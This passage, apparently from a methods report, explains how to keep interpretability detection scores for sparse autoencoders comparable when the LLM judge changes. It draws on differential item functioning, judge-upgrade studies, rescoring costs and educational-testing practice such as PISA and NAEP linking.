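First, both judges answer about the same passages, so the estimate of the difference between them is more precise than the formula implies. Second, each feature has several near-misses, and the judge uses the same explanation for all of them. If that explanation is too broad, the judge will probably get most of them wrong. Suppose the 300 answers per judge come from 60 features, five each, and answers about the same feature have a correlation of 0.3. That correlation alone would raise the standard error from 0.41 to about 0.61, and the difference would no longer meet ETS's rule for a large difference.

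McGrane, in *DIF with several person factors and repeated measures*, the guide to a software package, gives a solution for people who take the same test twice. The units of analysis should be the people, not the rows of data. The package even withholds the usual standard error in this situation, because it treats the rows as independent. The equivalent for judges is to calculate one number per feature:

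$$D_f=(\text{new}-\text{old})_{\text{near-misses}}-(\text{new}-\text{old})_{\text{other non-activating}}$$

Each term is a difference in the share of right answers. In the invented example, suppose 10 of each feature's 50 non-activating passages are near-misses. The averages per feature are:

| Invented data | Old judge right | New judge right | Difference in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 near-misses | 7.0 | 4.5 | −0.25 |
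| 40 others | 32.0 | 30.5 | −0.04 |

The average of $D_f$ is −0.21. If its standard deviation across the 200 features is 0.25, the 95% margin is about 0.035, so the new judge clearly has particular trouble with near-misses. Near-misses are a fifth of the non-activating passages, and accuracy on those passages is half of balanced accuracy. The extra errors therefore lower the new judge's score by only about 0.02, but that is as large as the difference between SAEs that the group wants to measure.

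The group can also keep the Mantel–Haenszel estimate and get its standard error from a bootstrap over features, or it can fit a multilevel model with a random term for each feature and each passage. Chen Kaptur (2024) recommends multilevel models for DIF in health surveys with clustered respondents, because they allow for correlated errors within a cluster. They would suit a study in which some features have many near-misses and others few.

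A judge's answers within one prompt can also depend on each other. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, scoring each aspect of an essay in a separate call halved the tendency for one overall impression to influence all the scores. A detection judge that answers about five passages at once may have a similar problem. Liu, Suesse and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Mantel–Haenszel Estimators for Simultaneous Differential Item Functioning Tests*, extend the Mantel–Haenszel method to questions that give clues about each other. Their extension handles dependence between questions, but not between two judges that answer the same questions.

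### Purifying the matching score

If some of the passages in the matching score have DIF, the matching is slightly wrong, which causes errors in the other tests. The usual remedy is purification, in which the analyst tests every kind of passage, removes the flagged kinds from the matching score, and repeats the tests until the list of flagged kinds stops changing.

Zwick concludes in a review that purification improves detection when most of the DIF favours the same group, but can reduce it when the DIF is balanced. Zwick, Ye and Isham (2013), in *An Investigation of the Efficacy of Criterion Refinement Procedures*, found similarly mixed results in simulations. Zwick still recommends purification when nobody knows what pattern of DIF to expect.

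For detection scores, a research group often knows in advance which passages will favor which judge. A new judge that says yes more readily has an advantage on activating passages and a disadvantage on non-activating ones, which is the balanced case. Purification might then remove most of whichever half it flagged first. Matching separately within each half accounts for the new judge's greater readiness to say yes, and purification can then address the remaining differences. Scott and colleagues add that purification suits long tests better than short ones, since every removal makes the matching score less precise. SAEBench has only four activating passages per feature, so purification would leave almost nothing to match on.

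Test makers usually count the studied question in the matching score, a practice that also needs care here. Zwick (1989), in *When Do Item Response Function and Mantel-Haenszel Definitions of Differential Item Functioning Coincide?*, explains that it has a theoretical basis under the Rasch model, though not in general. That argument applies to one question at a time. A group that tests 10 near-misses together should leave all 10 out of the matching score, because they would otherwise make up a fifth of a score based on 50 passages.

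### Separating the judges from the features

Some passages may be harder to judge for one kind of feature than for another, whichever judge is used. Near-misses, for instance, could be harder to judge for context-dependent features because those features have longer explanations. This would look like differential item functioning (DIF) between kinds of feature, but it wouldn't be a difference between the judges.

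*aiDIF*, a software package for comparing human and automated scoring, estimates the DIF between two groups of students under human scoring, the DIF under AI scoring, and the difference between them, which it labels DASB. If a question has large DIF under both and a DASB of zero, the AI has reproduced the human pattern. A research group could substitute the old judge for the human scorers, the new judge for the AI, and two kinds of feature for the groups of students. If near-misses were 0.5 logits harder for context-dependent features under the old judge and 0.9 logits harder under the new one, the DASB would be 0.4.

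The calculation uses four separately fitted item response models, so their zero points may not match. If one of them is off by 0.3, every DASB is off by 0.3, and the shift looks like DIF on every question. The package can estimate and remove this offset, assuming that most questions have no DASB. That assumption would fail if the new judge handled nearly every kind of passage differently for context-dependent features.

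By default the package also treats the four sets as independent, which overstates the uncertainty when both judges answer about the same passages. If each difficulty has a standard error of 0.10, the default gives the DASB a standard error of 0.20. If the judges' errors had a correlation of 0.6, the DASB's standard error would be about 0.13, and the example's 0.4 would be three standard errors from zero instead of two. The user has to supply the covariance to account for this correlation, because the package works from fitted parameters rather than individual answers.

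### DIF studies of automated scoring and chatbots

In *Does BERT Exacerbate Gender or L1 Biases in Automated English Speaking Assessment?*, Kwako, Wan and colleagues (2023) made this kind of comparison with real data. About 15,000 American pupils, with ten native languages among them, had taken an English test. Human raters had scored their spoken answers, and Kwako and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, to predict those scores from transcripts. They matched pupils on their listening, reading and writing, so that bias in the speaking scores couldn't affect the matching.

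In grades 9 to 12, the human scores already had moderate differential item functioning (DIF) by native language, averaging 0.196 standard deviations. The DIF in BERT's scores was 0.025 larger, with a confidence interval from 0.011 to 0.039, so BERT made the difference slightly worse but wasn't its main source. Without the human scores for comparison, BERT would have appeared responsible for all of it.

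The matching method would be useful for comparing judges. A group can run a third model on the same features and match on its scores, which keeps quirks specific to the old or new judge out of the matching. The third model will have its own quirks, though, and may share some with a judge from the same developer.

Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, treated students and chatbots as the two groups. Six chatbots took a chemistry test and part of a university entrance exam 20 times each. The two methods gave very different pictures:

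| Test | Questions | Flagged by Mantel–Haenszel | Flagged by logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 22 | 17 | 10 |
| Entrance exam | 40 | 29 | 10 |

Part of the gap arises because the logistic-regression method also required a minimum improvement in $R^2$. There may be too many flags in any case, because 20 runs of one chatbot are not as independent as 20 students. Rerunning a judge likewise reduces the noise in its answers but doesn't add features or passages to the study.

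The directions of the Mantel–Haenszel results also seem to be reversed. On the last chemistry question, 66% of students and 24% of chatbot runs were right, yet the question is listed as favouring chatbots under Mantel–Haenszel and students under logistic regression. This kind of mistake is easy to make because an odds ratio above 1 favours whichever group comes first in the formula. Checking a few flagged passages against the raw percentages would catch it.

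Zeinfeld and colleagues checked how many flags were false by replacing the chatbots with random samples of students 50 times and rerunning both methods. For judges, a second run of the old judge can replace the new judge in this check, because any DIF between two runs of the same model is false.

False flags matter most when there are few flags. If a group tests 20 kinds of passage at the 5% level, it should expect one flag even if the judges don't differ. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning* (2020), from the testing organisation ACT, warns that when only about 5% of questions have flags, many of these may be errors. A stricter threshold would remove some of them but would also miss real differences. Scott and colleagues describe a better option for a group with enough data, searching for DIF in one random half of the data and confirming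 it in the other.

### Possible causes

A flag shows that two judges differ, but not why. No study seems to have tested the reasons in interpretability judges, so the causes below are hypotheses. Testing each one requires an experiment that changes only that cause.

The new judge may be better at using words far from the activating token, which would fit its larger gain on context-dependent features in the invented example. To test this, the group can show both judges the same passages cut to 16, 32 and 64 tokens. It has to rerun the model being interpreted on the shortened text and keep only passages where the feature's activation hardly changes, because otherwise the right answer will change with the length. If context length is the cause, the gap between the judges should grow with longer passages.

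**Language.** A judge may be weaker in some languages than others, but comparing English passages with Portuguese ones isn't enough to show this, because the passages will differ in other ways. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, 5 of 11 judges changed significantly in severity between a Portuguese and an English set of essays. But changing the scoring format, with the same essays in the same language, shifted severity by −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations, about as much as changing the essay set did. A fairer test would be to choose features that respond to the same idea in both languages, translate the passages, and compute the activations again for each translation.

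The new judge may have memorised some of the test material, since its training data may include the passages or even public pages that list a feature's activations. Those pages are the more serious problem, because knowing a passage from *The Lord of the Rings* doesn't reveal whether a feature responds to it. The group can compare each judge's scores on the old test passages with its scores on passages written after both judges' training ended. If only the new judge does worse on the newer passages, memorisation is a plausible cause, though those passages might also be harder for it. Giving both judges shuffled explanations for the two sets would help to tell these causes apart, since a judge that has memorised the answers could stay above chance without a useful explanation.

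**A judge from the explainer's family.** Models from one developer may share habits of wording, so a judge may understand its own family's explanations better. Van der Ben and colleagues' weak evidence about Gemini Flash's own paraphrases points the same way. A group can test for this by having explainers from two families describe the same features and judges from both families score all the explanations. In an invented case:

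| Explanations from | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Family A | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Family B | 0.76 | 0.78 |

Explanations from family A score 0.02 higher on average across the two judges, but judge A scores them 0.04 higher and judge B scores both families' explanations the same. This difference of 0.04 between the judges could come from a family effect, but with only one judge per family, it could also be a peculiarity of these two models. If it is a family effect, a group that replaces both explainer and judge with models from one new family would see a gain that a conversion fitted to the old explanations can't remove.

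Ambiguous passages could also cause DIF. *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems*, a 2026 thesis, analyses five language models' answers under 6,005 versions of a prompt, treating the versions as the groups. A small set of tasks became easier or harder in ways that the prompt's wording, order and format didn't predict, which the thesis attributes to ambiguity in the tasks. In detection, a passage is ambiguous when the feature's activation is barely above zero, because either answer is then defensible. The judges may also differ in how they use accidental cues, as in Neuronpedia's fuzzing tests.

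Stronger judges also disagree with people about which ratings are hard. In a study of news summaries, Cong and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.04 between models and people on the hardness of individual ratings, even after leaving out the smallest models.

### When to drop a flagged passage

Briggs, in *Differential Item Functioning*, describes DIF as necessary but not sufficient for bias. A question about carrying heavy objects may have DIF between men and women and still belong in a survey of physical strength. Whether to keep a flagged passage depends on whether the cause of its DIF is part of what the score is supposed to measure.

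A detection score is meant to measure how well an explanation lets a reader tell activating passages from others. A group therefore has good reason to drop passages with wrong or doubtful answers, accidental cues, or text that one judge has memorised, since these problems have nothing to do with the explanation. It is less clear whether to drop passages because the judges differ on a particular language. If the score is meant to describe features in English, Portuguese passages don't belong in the test, but if the SAE comes from a multilingual model and the group wants to cover all its features, removing them would leave out part of what it set out to measure.

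Near-misses should stay, even when their DIF is large. They expose explanations that are too broad, and without them "American football positions" would score as well as a more precise description. Removing them wouldn't bring the judges' scores closer together either. In the invented example, the old judge's balanced accuracy would rise from 0.74 to 0.75 and the new judge's from 0.80 to 0.83, so the shift would grow from 0.06 to 0.08.

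Dropping every flagged passage could also remove some of the most informative ones. In ACT's study, questions that distinguished well between strong and weak students were more likely to favour White students, and those that distinguished poorly were more likely to favour minority students. McGrane advises against changing a measure in response to a statistical flag without explaining why the item behaves differently.

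If a group drops passages, it has to recalculate the old judge's scores from the stored answers and fit the conversion again. If it keeps passages with DIF, the conversion is valid only for tests with a similar share of them. In the invented example, doubling the near-misses from 10 to 20 of the 50 non-activating passages would lower the new judge's score by about 0.02 more than the old judge's, so the correct shift would fall from 0.06 to about 0.04.

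## Choosing whether to convert, rescore or keep the old judge

A group with complete records often doesn't need to convert scores. It can instead rescore its old material with the new judge, keep running the old judge if it has the weights, or start a new series. The best choice depends partly on how the two judges differ. The most detailed evidence on this comes from *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, the October 2026 study, which looked at judges that rate research proposals rather than interpretability work.

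### Changes of origin, order and resolution

The study compared three pairs of open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep unchanged: Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, Gemma 3 and 4, and Mistral-Small 3.1 and 3.2. The material was 348 proposals based on machine-learning conference submissions, with human reviewers' scores and the flaws those reviewers had found. The study describes the score that judge version $v$ gives to proposal $x$ as

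$$s_v(x)=g_v\big(w_v^\top z(x)+b_v\big)$$

where $z(x)$ is a list of assessments on criteria such as soundness and novelty, $w_v$ holds the weights of the criteria, $b_v$ is an offset, and $g_v$ is an increasing function that turns the result into a score.

A change in $b_v$ shifts the origin of the scale, making the judge stricter or more lenient. The proposals stay in the same order, so a conversion can undo the shift.

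Changing $w_v$ can change how proposals rank. Suppose proposal A gets 8 for soundness and 4 for novelty, and proposal B gets 5 and 6. With equal weights, A leads by 6.0 to 5.5. If the new judge gives novelty 80% of the weight, B leads by 5.8 to 4.8, and no increasing conversion of the new overall scores can put A back in front.

If $g_v$ becomes nearly flat, the judge gives almost everything the same score. In detection, for example, a judge that answered "no" to every passage would give every feature a balanced accuracy of 0.50.

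Shifts and separation in the table are in standard deviations. A positive shift means the new judge is stricter. Separation is the gap between the average scores of clean and flawed anchors. The pool consists of proposals outside the anchor set.

| | Qwen | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift on the anchors | −0.31 | +0.30 | −0.65 |
| Shift on the pool | −0.33 | +0.11 | −0.45 |
| Separation, old → new judge | 1.88 → 3.17 | 1.00 → 3.92 | 0.73 → 0.24 |
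| Turnover in the top 30% | 37% | 39% | 59% |

The Qwen upgrade mainly shifted the whole scale, with Qwen 3.6 scoring weak, middling and strong proposals more leniently. A linear conversion fitted to 80 proposals typically removed about 80% of the difference between the judges' mean scores, but it did little to bring their scores for individual proposals closer together. Even a linear conversion fitted to the whole pool only reduced the spread of the differences between the judges from 1.14 points to 1.06.

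For Gemma, the average shift combines shifts in opposite directions. When proposals were grouped by human reviewers' ratings, Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.80 standard deviations on the lowest-rated third, but more lenient by 0.20 on the middle third and by 0.43 on the top third. Because human scores define these groups, regression to the mean in the old judge's scores can't explain the reversal. Gemma 4's ranking of the proposals was probably also better, since its scores had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the reviewers' ratings of soundness, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five judges.

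Mistral-Small 3.2 lost resolution, giving 93% of the pool the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal and listed more flaws for the flawed anchors than for the clean ones, so it failed at turning its assessment into a number. The same model worked normally on 48 pieces of code, where no single score made up more than 31% of the total. Yang and colleagues likewise found that no judge was best on all four of their datasets. A group therefore has to test a new judge on the group's own features and passages.

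Two lists drawn at random would differ in 70% of their entries, so a turnover of 59% is close to chance. Rerunning the same version of Qwen changed 24% to 29% of its list, so the upgrade itself accounts for roughly 12 percentage points. An appendix to the study gives a range of 34% to 52% for the same three upgrades, which does not include the 59% in the main results. Ties may explain the discrepancy. With Mistral-Small 3.2, 86% of pairs of proposals had equal scores, so its top 30% depended largely on how the software broke ties.

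The study also tested whether differences in background knowledge explained the gap between the versions. Giving both the same facts about each proposal narrowed the gap by only 0.06 standard deviations, with a confidence interval that included zero. Adding background to the prompt is therefore not a promising way to restore an old scale.

### An anchor test before the switch

*Version Shift* proposes a test of about 200 judge calls on an anchor set before a new judge goes into use. It has three questions, in this order:

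| Question | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Has the judge lost resolution? | More than half of its scores are identical, or separation is below 0.30 | Don't use it |
| Has the order changed? | The two versions' rankings agree less than two runs of either version do | Rescore, or keep the old judge |
| Has only the origin changed? | More than 10% of accept-or-reject decisions change | Convert |

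The study then tried the test on two pairs of commercial models that it had not used to set the thresholds. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on the anchors, and 12.5% of decisions changed. DeepSeek V4 Pro was more lenient than V4 Flash by 0.42 standard deviations, and 16.7% of decisions changed. Both new judges separated clean from flawed anchors well, so the study recommended converting in both cases.

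The study checked this verdict for the GPT pair on 220 more proposals. The shift was 0.73 standard deviations, much larger than on the anchors, and 33% of decisions changed. A conversion fitted to the anchors reduced that to 19%, still more than half the original rate. The study did not run this check on the DeepSeek pair.

These verdicts used only the thresholds for resolution and changed decisions. They left out the question about order, which the GPT pair would have failed because the rank correlation between its two versions on the anchors was 0.85, compared with 0.89 and 0.92 between runs of the same version. Qwen, the study's clearest change of origin, would have failed too. With enough data, almost any real difference between judges will make them agree less than reruns of the same judge do, so the verdict under the published test would nearly always be to rescore. A group should decide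 in advance how large a drop in agreement matters, for example by setting how many features may leave its list of the best 50.

The thresholds are conventions that were formalised after much of the study's data existed. The two commercial pairs were used only to test whether the diagnosis generalised. The judges rated proposals without an answer key, so the study doesn't show that a separation of 0.30 or a limit of 10% is appropriate for detection scores.

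The questions themselves suit detection, with shuffled explanations in place of flawed proposals. Suppose the group in the invented example passes features that score above 0.85. If the scores follow a bivariate normal distribution, about 33 of the 200 features (16%) would pass with one judge and fail with the other. The linear conversion would reduce that number to about 18 (9%).

### When rescoring makes a conversion unnecessary

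In the invented example, the new judge has scored every feature the group had tested in the original SAE. The newer SAE's gain in the old judge's units is therefore

$$\big[0.74+1.25\,(0.82-0.80)\big]-0.74=1.25\,(0.82-0.80)=0.025$$

The old mean of 0.74 cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, so the conversion only multiplies the gain and its margin by 1.25, from 0.020 ± 0.016 to 0.025 ± 0.020. This doesn't make the gain any easier or harder to distinguish from zero, so the group can report 0.80 and 0.82 without converting them.

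This comparison doesn't require the same shift for every kind of feature, but it shows only how the SAEs compare under the new judge. If 80% of the newer SAE's features depended on context, as in the earlier variation of the example, the old judge would have given it about 0.73, slightly less than the original SAE's 0.74, while the new judge would still have scored the newer SAE higher. Both results could be right, because the two judges read the explanations differently.

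Rescoring requires the original explanations and passages, because a fresh draw moved scores so much for van der Ben and colleagues. Even good records may be incomplete. Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing runs lacked the positions of the marked tokens, so Chen had to reconstruct them. Chen confirmed the result by running a fixed version of the scoring code on all 2,030 stored runs. The original software must also be able to read the new judge's answers. It couldn't do so in 25% of calls to Gemma 3 27B, Chen's replacement for the retired Gemini judge, which left only 386 of 500 features for the comparison.

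A conversion is still useful in four situations:

- **The old passages or explanations are gone.** The group can't rescore that SAE, but it can convert new scores if it has an anchor set that both judges scored.
- **A threshold is in the old units.** In the invented example, a pass mark of 0.85 on the old scale corresponds to 0.80 + (0.85 − 0.74)/1.25, or about 0.89, on the new one.
- **The comparison is with another group's results.** Papers often give only average scores, which nobody can rescore.
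- **Rescoring every feature would cost too much.**

Rebuilding another group's test is a poor substitute for having its data. Paulo and colleagues compared two SAEs on Gemma 2 9B and reported a median fuzzing score 0.03 higher for the one with 131,000 features than for the one with 16,000. When Chen built new tests for the same two SAEs, Llama-3.1-70B scored the larger one 0.025 lower, with a confidence interval that included zero. Chen's tests used different explanations and passages, so the disagreement is weak evidence about the judge.

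### What rescoring costs

Scoring 100 passages per feature in batches of five takes 20 calls. EleutherAI measured about 778 input tokens and 12 output tokens per call in 2024, so each feature uses roughly 15,600 input tokens and 240 output tokens. The table applies recent prices to those counts. *Explanation-Guided Evolution of LLM-driven Feature Engineering* (2026) gives the prices for DeepSeek and Claude, CostBench's *OpenAI API Usage Pricing* gives the price for GPT-6 Luna, and Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) gives the price for GPT-5.6 Terra.

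| Judge | Price per million tokens, input / output | 200 features | 100,000 features | 1 million features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | $0.018 / $0.64 | $0.09 | $43 | $430 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.34 | $170 | $1,700 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2 / $12 | $6.80 | $3,400 | $34,000 |

At these prices, cost is rarely a good reason not to rescore. Even rescoring a collection the size of SAEBench's, with 200 SAEs, 1,000 features from each and 14 passages per feature, would cost about $50 with GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI charges half the standard rate for batch processing, which suits this kind of work.

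Actual bills can be much higher. If GPT-6 Luna wrote 500 tokens of reasoning before each answer, scoring a million features would cost about $6,700 instead of $1,700. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports spending about $45 to score 540 features on both detection and fuzzing, in a pipeline that used GPT-4.1. At that rate, a million features would cost about $83,000. But prices are falling fast. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80% in July 2026, and GPT-6 Luna costs at most half the reduced price.

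A group that needs only an SAE's mean score can rescore a random sample instead of millions of features. With a standard deviation of 0.08, a sample of 1,000 features gives a standard error of about 0.0025. Rescoring every feature matters mainly when people will use the scores of individual features.

Partial rescoring can help there too. *Version Shift* tried to recover the new Qwen judge's top 30% without rescoring the whole pool. The unconverted old scores gave an F1 of 0.78. Converting them and mixing in the new judge's scores for the proposals it had rescored raised the F1 to 0.83. A more elaborate statistical model, with 80 to 150 calls to the new judge, reached 0.90 to 0.94. It would make sense to rescore features close to the cut-off first.

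### Keeping a frozen judge

If the old judge is an open-weight model, a group can keep using it and avoid linking altogether. Running the judge from a local copy prevents the provider from changing it without notice, which *Who Drifted* (2026) points out can happen with hosted models.

But the same weights don't guarantee the same scores. The Llama-3.1-70B runs stored on Neuronpedia had an average fuzzing score of 0.812. When Chen ran the same model locally on the same tests, it averaged 0.861. That difference of 0.049 is nearly as large as the shift between the two judges in the invented example. Randomness in the sampled answers should largely average out over 500 features, so the serving software or numerical precision is a likelier cause. A group that freezes a judge should also freeze both of these, and check that the whole setup still reproduces its stored scores.

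The larger drawback is that a frozen judge doesn't improve. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied this in judges trained to pick the correct one of two answers. They divided the models that wrote the answers into an older, weaker group and a newer, stronger one. On olympiad-style maths problems, the weaker models were right 17% to 26% of the time and the stronger ones 42% to 50%. The researchers then trained three judge models, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, on answers from one group or the other.

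Every judge trained on the weaker models' answers did worse on the stronger models' answers. A strong model's mistakes may be harder to spot, so this drop alone doesn't prove that the judges were out of date. Comparing two judges on the same answers is a fairer test. Training on the stronger models' answers improved accuracy on those answers in every case, and the biggest judge gained the most, at 7.6 percentage points.

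The reverse change was much less harmful. Judges trained on the newer answers did about as well on the old answers as the judges they replaced, and some did better. This supports rescoring old material with a new judge, at least for accuracy. Singh and colleagues also found that training an old judge further on new answers removed much of its disadvantage. But further training produces a new judge, so the group would have to link it to the old one.

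The parallel with interpretability is loose, because detection judges usually work from a prompt without special training, but the risk is similar. As explainers improve, their explanations may rely on distinctions that an old judge can't recognize, and its scores would then stay flat while the explanations got better. The Gemma example involves the same trade-off, since keeping Gemma 3 would have preserved the old ranking but given up a judge that agreed much better with human reviewers.

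A frozen judge is therefore better suited to checking continuity than to measuring progress. A group can run it on a sample of each new SAE and use a stronger judge for its main results. If the stronger judge's scores rise and the frozen judge's don't, the explanations may have improved in ways the frozen judge can't detect, or the stronger judge may be using a cue in the passages. Scoring shuffled explanations can help distinguish these two cases.

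### Which action to choose

Starting a new series makes sense when the group can't rescore and has no sound basis for converting the old scores, or when the old test had a fault the group doesn't want to carry forward. The old scores can still be compared with each other, and marking the break keeps readers from comparing scores across it.

| Situation | Action | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The group has the old explanations and passages and can afford the calls | Rescore, and compare under the new judge without converting | Real explanations score well above shuffled ones, and nearly all answers are readable |
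| There are millions of features, and only averages matter | Rescore a random sample from each SAE | The margin is small compared with the gap between SAEs |
| There are millions of features, and individual scores matter | Convert, and rescore features near the cut-off | The judges rank features almost as consistently as two runs of one judge |
| Some old material is missing, but both judges have scored an anchor set | Convert average scores | One conversion fits every kind of feature in the SAEs compared |
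| A threshold or another group's average is in the old units | Convert that number and give its margin | The passages, prompt and type of score match |
| The new judge gives nearly every feature the same score | Keep the old judge and try another prompt or model | The fault isn't in the software that reads the answers |
| The old judge is open-weight and continuity matters most | Keep it, and run a stronger judge on a sample | The frozen set-up reproduces its stored scores |
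| The judges measure different things and the old material is missing, or the old test was faulty | Start a new series | The new test is free of the old fault, and the group stores everything needed to rescore it |

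## Keeping a series comparable through many replacements

A series that runs for years will outlast several judges. Linking each new judge to the previous one and applying the conversions in turn can continue the series, but every link adds error.

In the invented example, the shift between the two judges has a standard error of 0.0037. Suppose the group replaces its judge four more times, draws a fresh anchor set of 200 features for each link, and gets the same precision every time. The standard error of the whole chain is

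$$\sqrt{5\times0.0037^2}=0.0083$$

and the 95% margin is 0.016, nearly as large as the gain of 0.02 that the group wants to measure. Biases add up faster than random errors. If every link is wrong by 0.01 in the same direction, the chain is wrong by 0.05, and larger anchor sets don't help.

An unrepresentative anchor set can easily bias the estimated shift by 0.01. In the invented example, the shift was 0.030 for single-token features and 0.105 for context-dependent ones, so an anchor set with 13 percentage points too few context-dependent features would make the shift look 0.01 too small. If this error recurred at each of five replacements, the converted scores would rise by 0.05 in total with no improvement in the explanations.

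The random errors accumulate because each link uses different anchors. If every judge scores the same anchors once and the group stores the scores, the intermediate judges' scores cancel out. The shift from the first judge to the second plus the shift from the second to the third equals the shift from the first to the third. The intermediate scores also cancel in linear conversions, but not in regressions. With a correlation of 0.85 at each step, five successive regressions would shrink the spread of the converted scores to 0.85⁵, or 44%, of the first judge's.

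### Linking every judge to the first

A group that has kept the first judge's scores, along with the explanations and passages used to produce them, can link each new judge directly to the first, so that the sixth judge is one link away from the first instead of five.

Judges several generations apart may agree less, which makes a direct link noisier. But even if the correlation between the first and sixth judges fell to 0.60, the standard error of the shift would be 0.0058, still below the chain's 0.0083. With these standard deviations, the chain would be more precise only if the correlation were below about 0.15, and neither link would be very useful then.

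Direct links stop working when the anchors become too easy for newer judges. Suppose a later judge averages 0.97 on the invented anchors, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The linear conversion then multiplies every difference between features by five. With 100 passages per feature, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 0.017, so nearly three-quarters of the variance being magnified is noise.

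Published anchors can also end up in a new judge's training data. If memorised answers raise its anchor scores by 0.03 but don't help it on a new SAE, the conversion subtracts 0.03 too much and the new SAE looks worse than it is. A group can guard against this by leaving part of the anchor set unpublished and checking whether the shift is larger on the published part. This protection is incomplete for a hosted judge, because its provider still receives every passage the group sends.

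The anchors may also stop resembling the features that the group now studies. PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, has the same problem when it revises its definition of a subject. The OECD warns that the change in a country's mathematics results from 2018 to 2022 partly reflects how well its students do, relative to other countries, on skills that the new definition emphasises. If a new kind of SAE produces features that the old anchors don't cover, a link through those anchors can't show how the first judge would have scored those features.

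### Replacing some anchors and keeping others

Testing programmes replace only some of their ageing questions at a time. According to *Estimating Linking Error in PIRLS*, each round of TIMSS and PIRLS, two international school tests, shares 60% of its questions with the next. In eighth-grade mathematics, the 2007 and 2011 rounds of TIMSS had 126 questions in common.

While its current judge is still running, a research group could keep 120 of its 200 anchor features, add 80 from its newest SAE, and have both the current judge and its replacement score all 200. The 120 old features link the replacement's scores directly to the first judge's. The 80 new ones connect to the first judge's scores only through the current judge's conversion, so they carry the error of one more conversion.

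The group can check whether the old anchors have aged by comparing the shift between the two judges on the old anchors with their shift on the new ones. With the invented figures, the difference between the two shifts has a 95% margin of 0.015. A larger difference would mean that the old anchors have become too easy, the replacement has memorised them, or the new ones are a different kind of feature. The group would have to find out which before using either shift.

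Replacing a random 40% of the features each time would eventually leave too few of the originals to compare a new judge directly with the first. After five rounds, only about 16 of the original 200 would remain, and the estimated shift from the first judge would have a standard error of 0.013. It is better to keep a permanent core and rotate the rest. In the invented example, a core of 108 features is enough for a margin of 0.01.

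PISA also checks whether its old questions still work as they used to. According to the OECD's *The construction of reporting scales and of indices*, 74 of the 234 mathematics questions in 2022 came from earlier rounds. The analysts first fixed the difficulty of these questions at the 2018 values, then let it vary for questions where those values no longer fit students' answers. An interpretability group that uses fixed-parameter calibration could test its old passages in the same way.

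### A bridge study with its numbers

When a testing programme changes how it gives a test, it often runs the old and new versions side by side for one round, which it calls a bridge study. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the US government's recurring test of school pupils, did this in 2017 when it moved from paper to tablets. NCES (2018), the agency responsible for NAEP, designed that round assuming that scores from the two versions would not be comparable without linking. According to NAEP, analysts first extended the trend from 2015 to 2017 using only the paper results, because most of the questions had appeared in both years.

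A later bridge study covered a smaller change, NAEP's move in 2024 from Microsoft Surface Pro tablets to Chromebooks for its twelfth-grade tests. Donoghue and Xu describe the design in *2024 NAEP Digital Device Bridge Study for Mathematics and Reading*. Within each school, the organisers assigned 13 students to the old device for every 12 assigned to the new one, so NAEP could have continued the trend from the old-device results alone if the link had failed.

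| 2024, grade 12 | Mathematics | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 182 | 138 |
| Average score per question, Surface Pro / Chromebook | 37.8% / 37.7% | 55.2% / 54.9% |
| Difference in scale scores (standard error) | 0.4 (0.6) | 0.5 (0.7) |

Neither difference was statistically significant, so NAEP combined the two samples. The margins of error are about 1.2 and 1.4 points, which rules out a large effect for students as a whole. The evidence for small groups is much weaker. Students with disabilities scored 3.6 points higher on the Surface Pro in mathematics and 3.6 points lower in reading, with standard errors of about 2. For American Indian and Alaska Native students, the mathematics difference was 5.6 points, with a standard error of 5.8. None of these differences is significant, but a real difference of several points in these groups could have gone undetected.

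The equivalent for judges is to have the outgoing judge score the newest SAE in full, not just a sample. The group then has at least one new result on the old judge's scale, even if the link between the two judges' scores turns out to be poor.

### Including link error in the margins

PISA publishes the uncertainty of its links and adds it to every comparison between years. The OECD's *Comparing reading, mathematics and science performance across PISA cycles* (2019) gives the standard error of a change between 2018 and an earlier year $t$ as

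$$\sigma(\Delta)=\sqrt{\sigma_{2018}^2+\sigma_t^2+\text{link error}^2}$$

where $\sigma_{2018}$ and $\sigma_t$ are the standard errors of the two means. The link errors are in PISA points. When the OECD first set each scale, the average was 500 and the standard deviation was 100.

| 2018 compared with | Reading | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 3.93 | 2.33 | 1.51 |
| 2012 | 3.74 | 3.34 | 4.01 |
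| 2009 | 3.52 | 3.54 | 3.59 |
| 2006 | 5.24 | 3.18 | 3.47 |
| 2003 | 7.77 | 2.80 | – |
| 2000 | 4.04 | – | – |

These errors don't grow steadily with time, as they would if each round were linked only to the previous one. One reason is that PISA has estimated its questions' difficulties from several rounds of data together.

Link error can be larger than all other sources of error combined. If a country's mean reading scores in 2015 and 2018 each had a standard error of 2.5 points, the margin of error for the change would be 6.9 points without link error and 10.4 with it. Testing more students would reduce the two standard errors but not the link error.

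The same is true of SAEs. If two SAEs' means each have a standard error of 0.003, the margin for their difference is 0.008 when one judge scored both. It rises to 0.011 if the comparison crosses one link with the invented error of 0.0037, and to 0.018 if it crosses five such links. All SAEs whose scores go through the same conversion share its link error, so averaging over many SAEs doesn't reduce it either. Comparisons between SAEs scored by the same judge need no link error, just as PISA leaves it out when comparing boys and girls in a single year.

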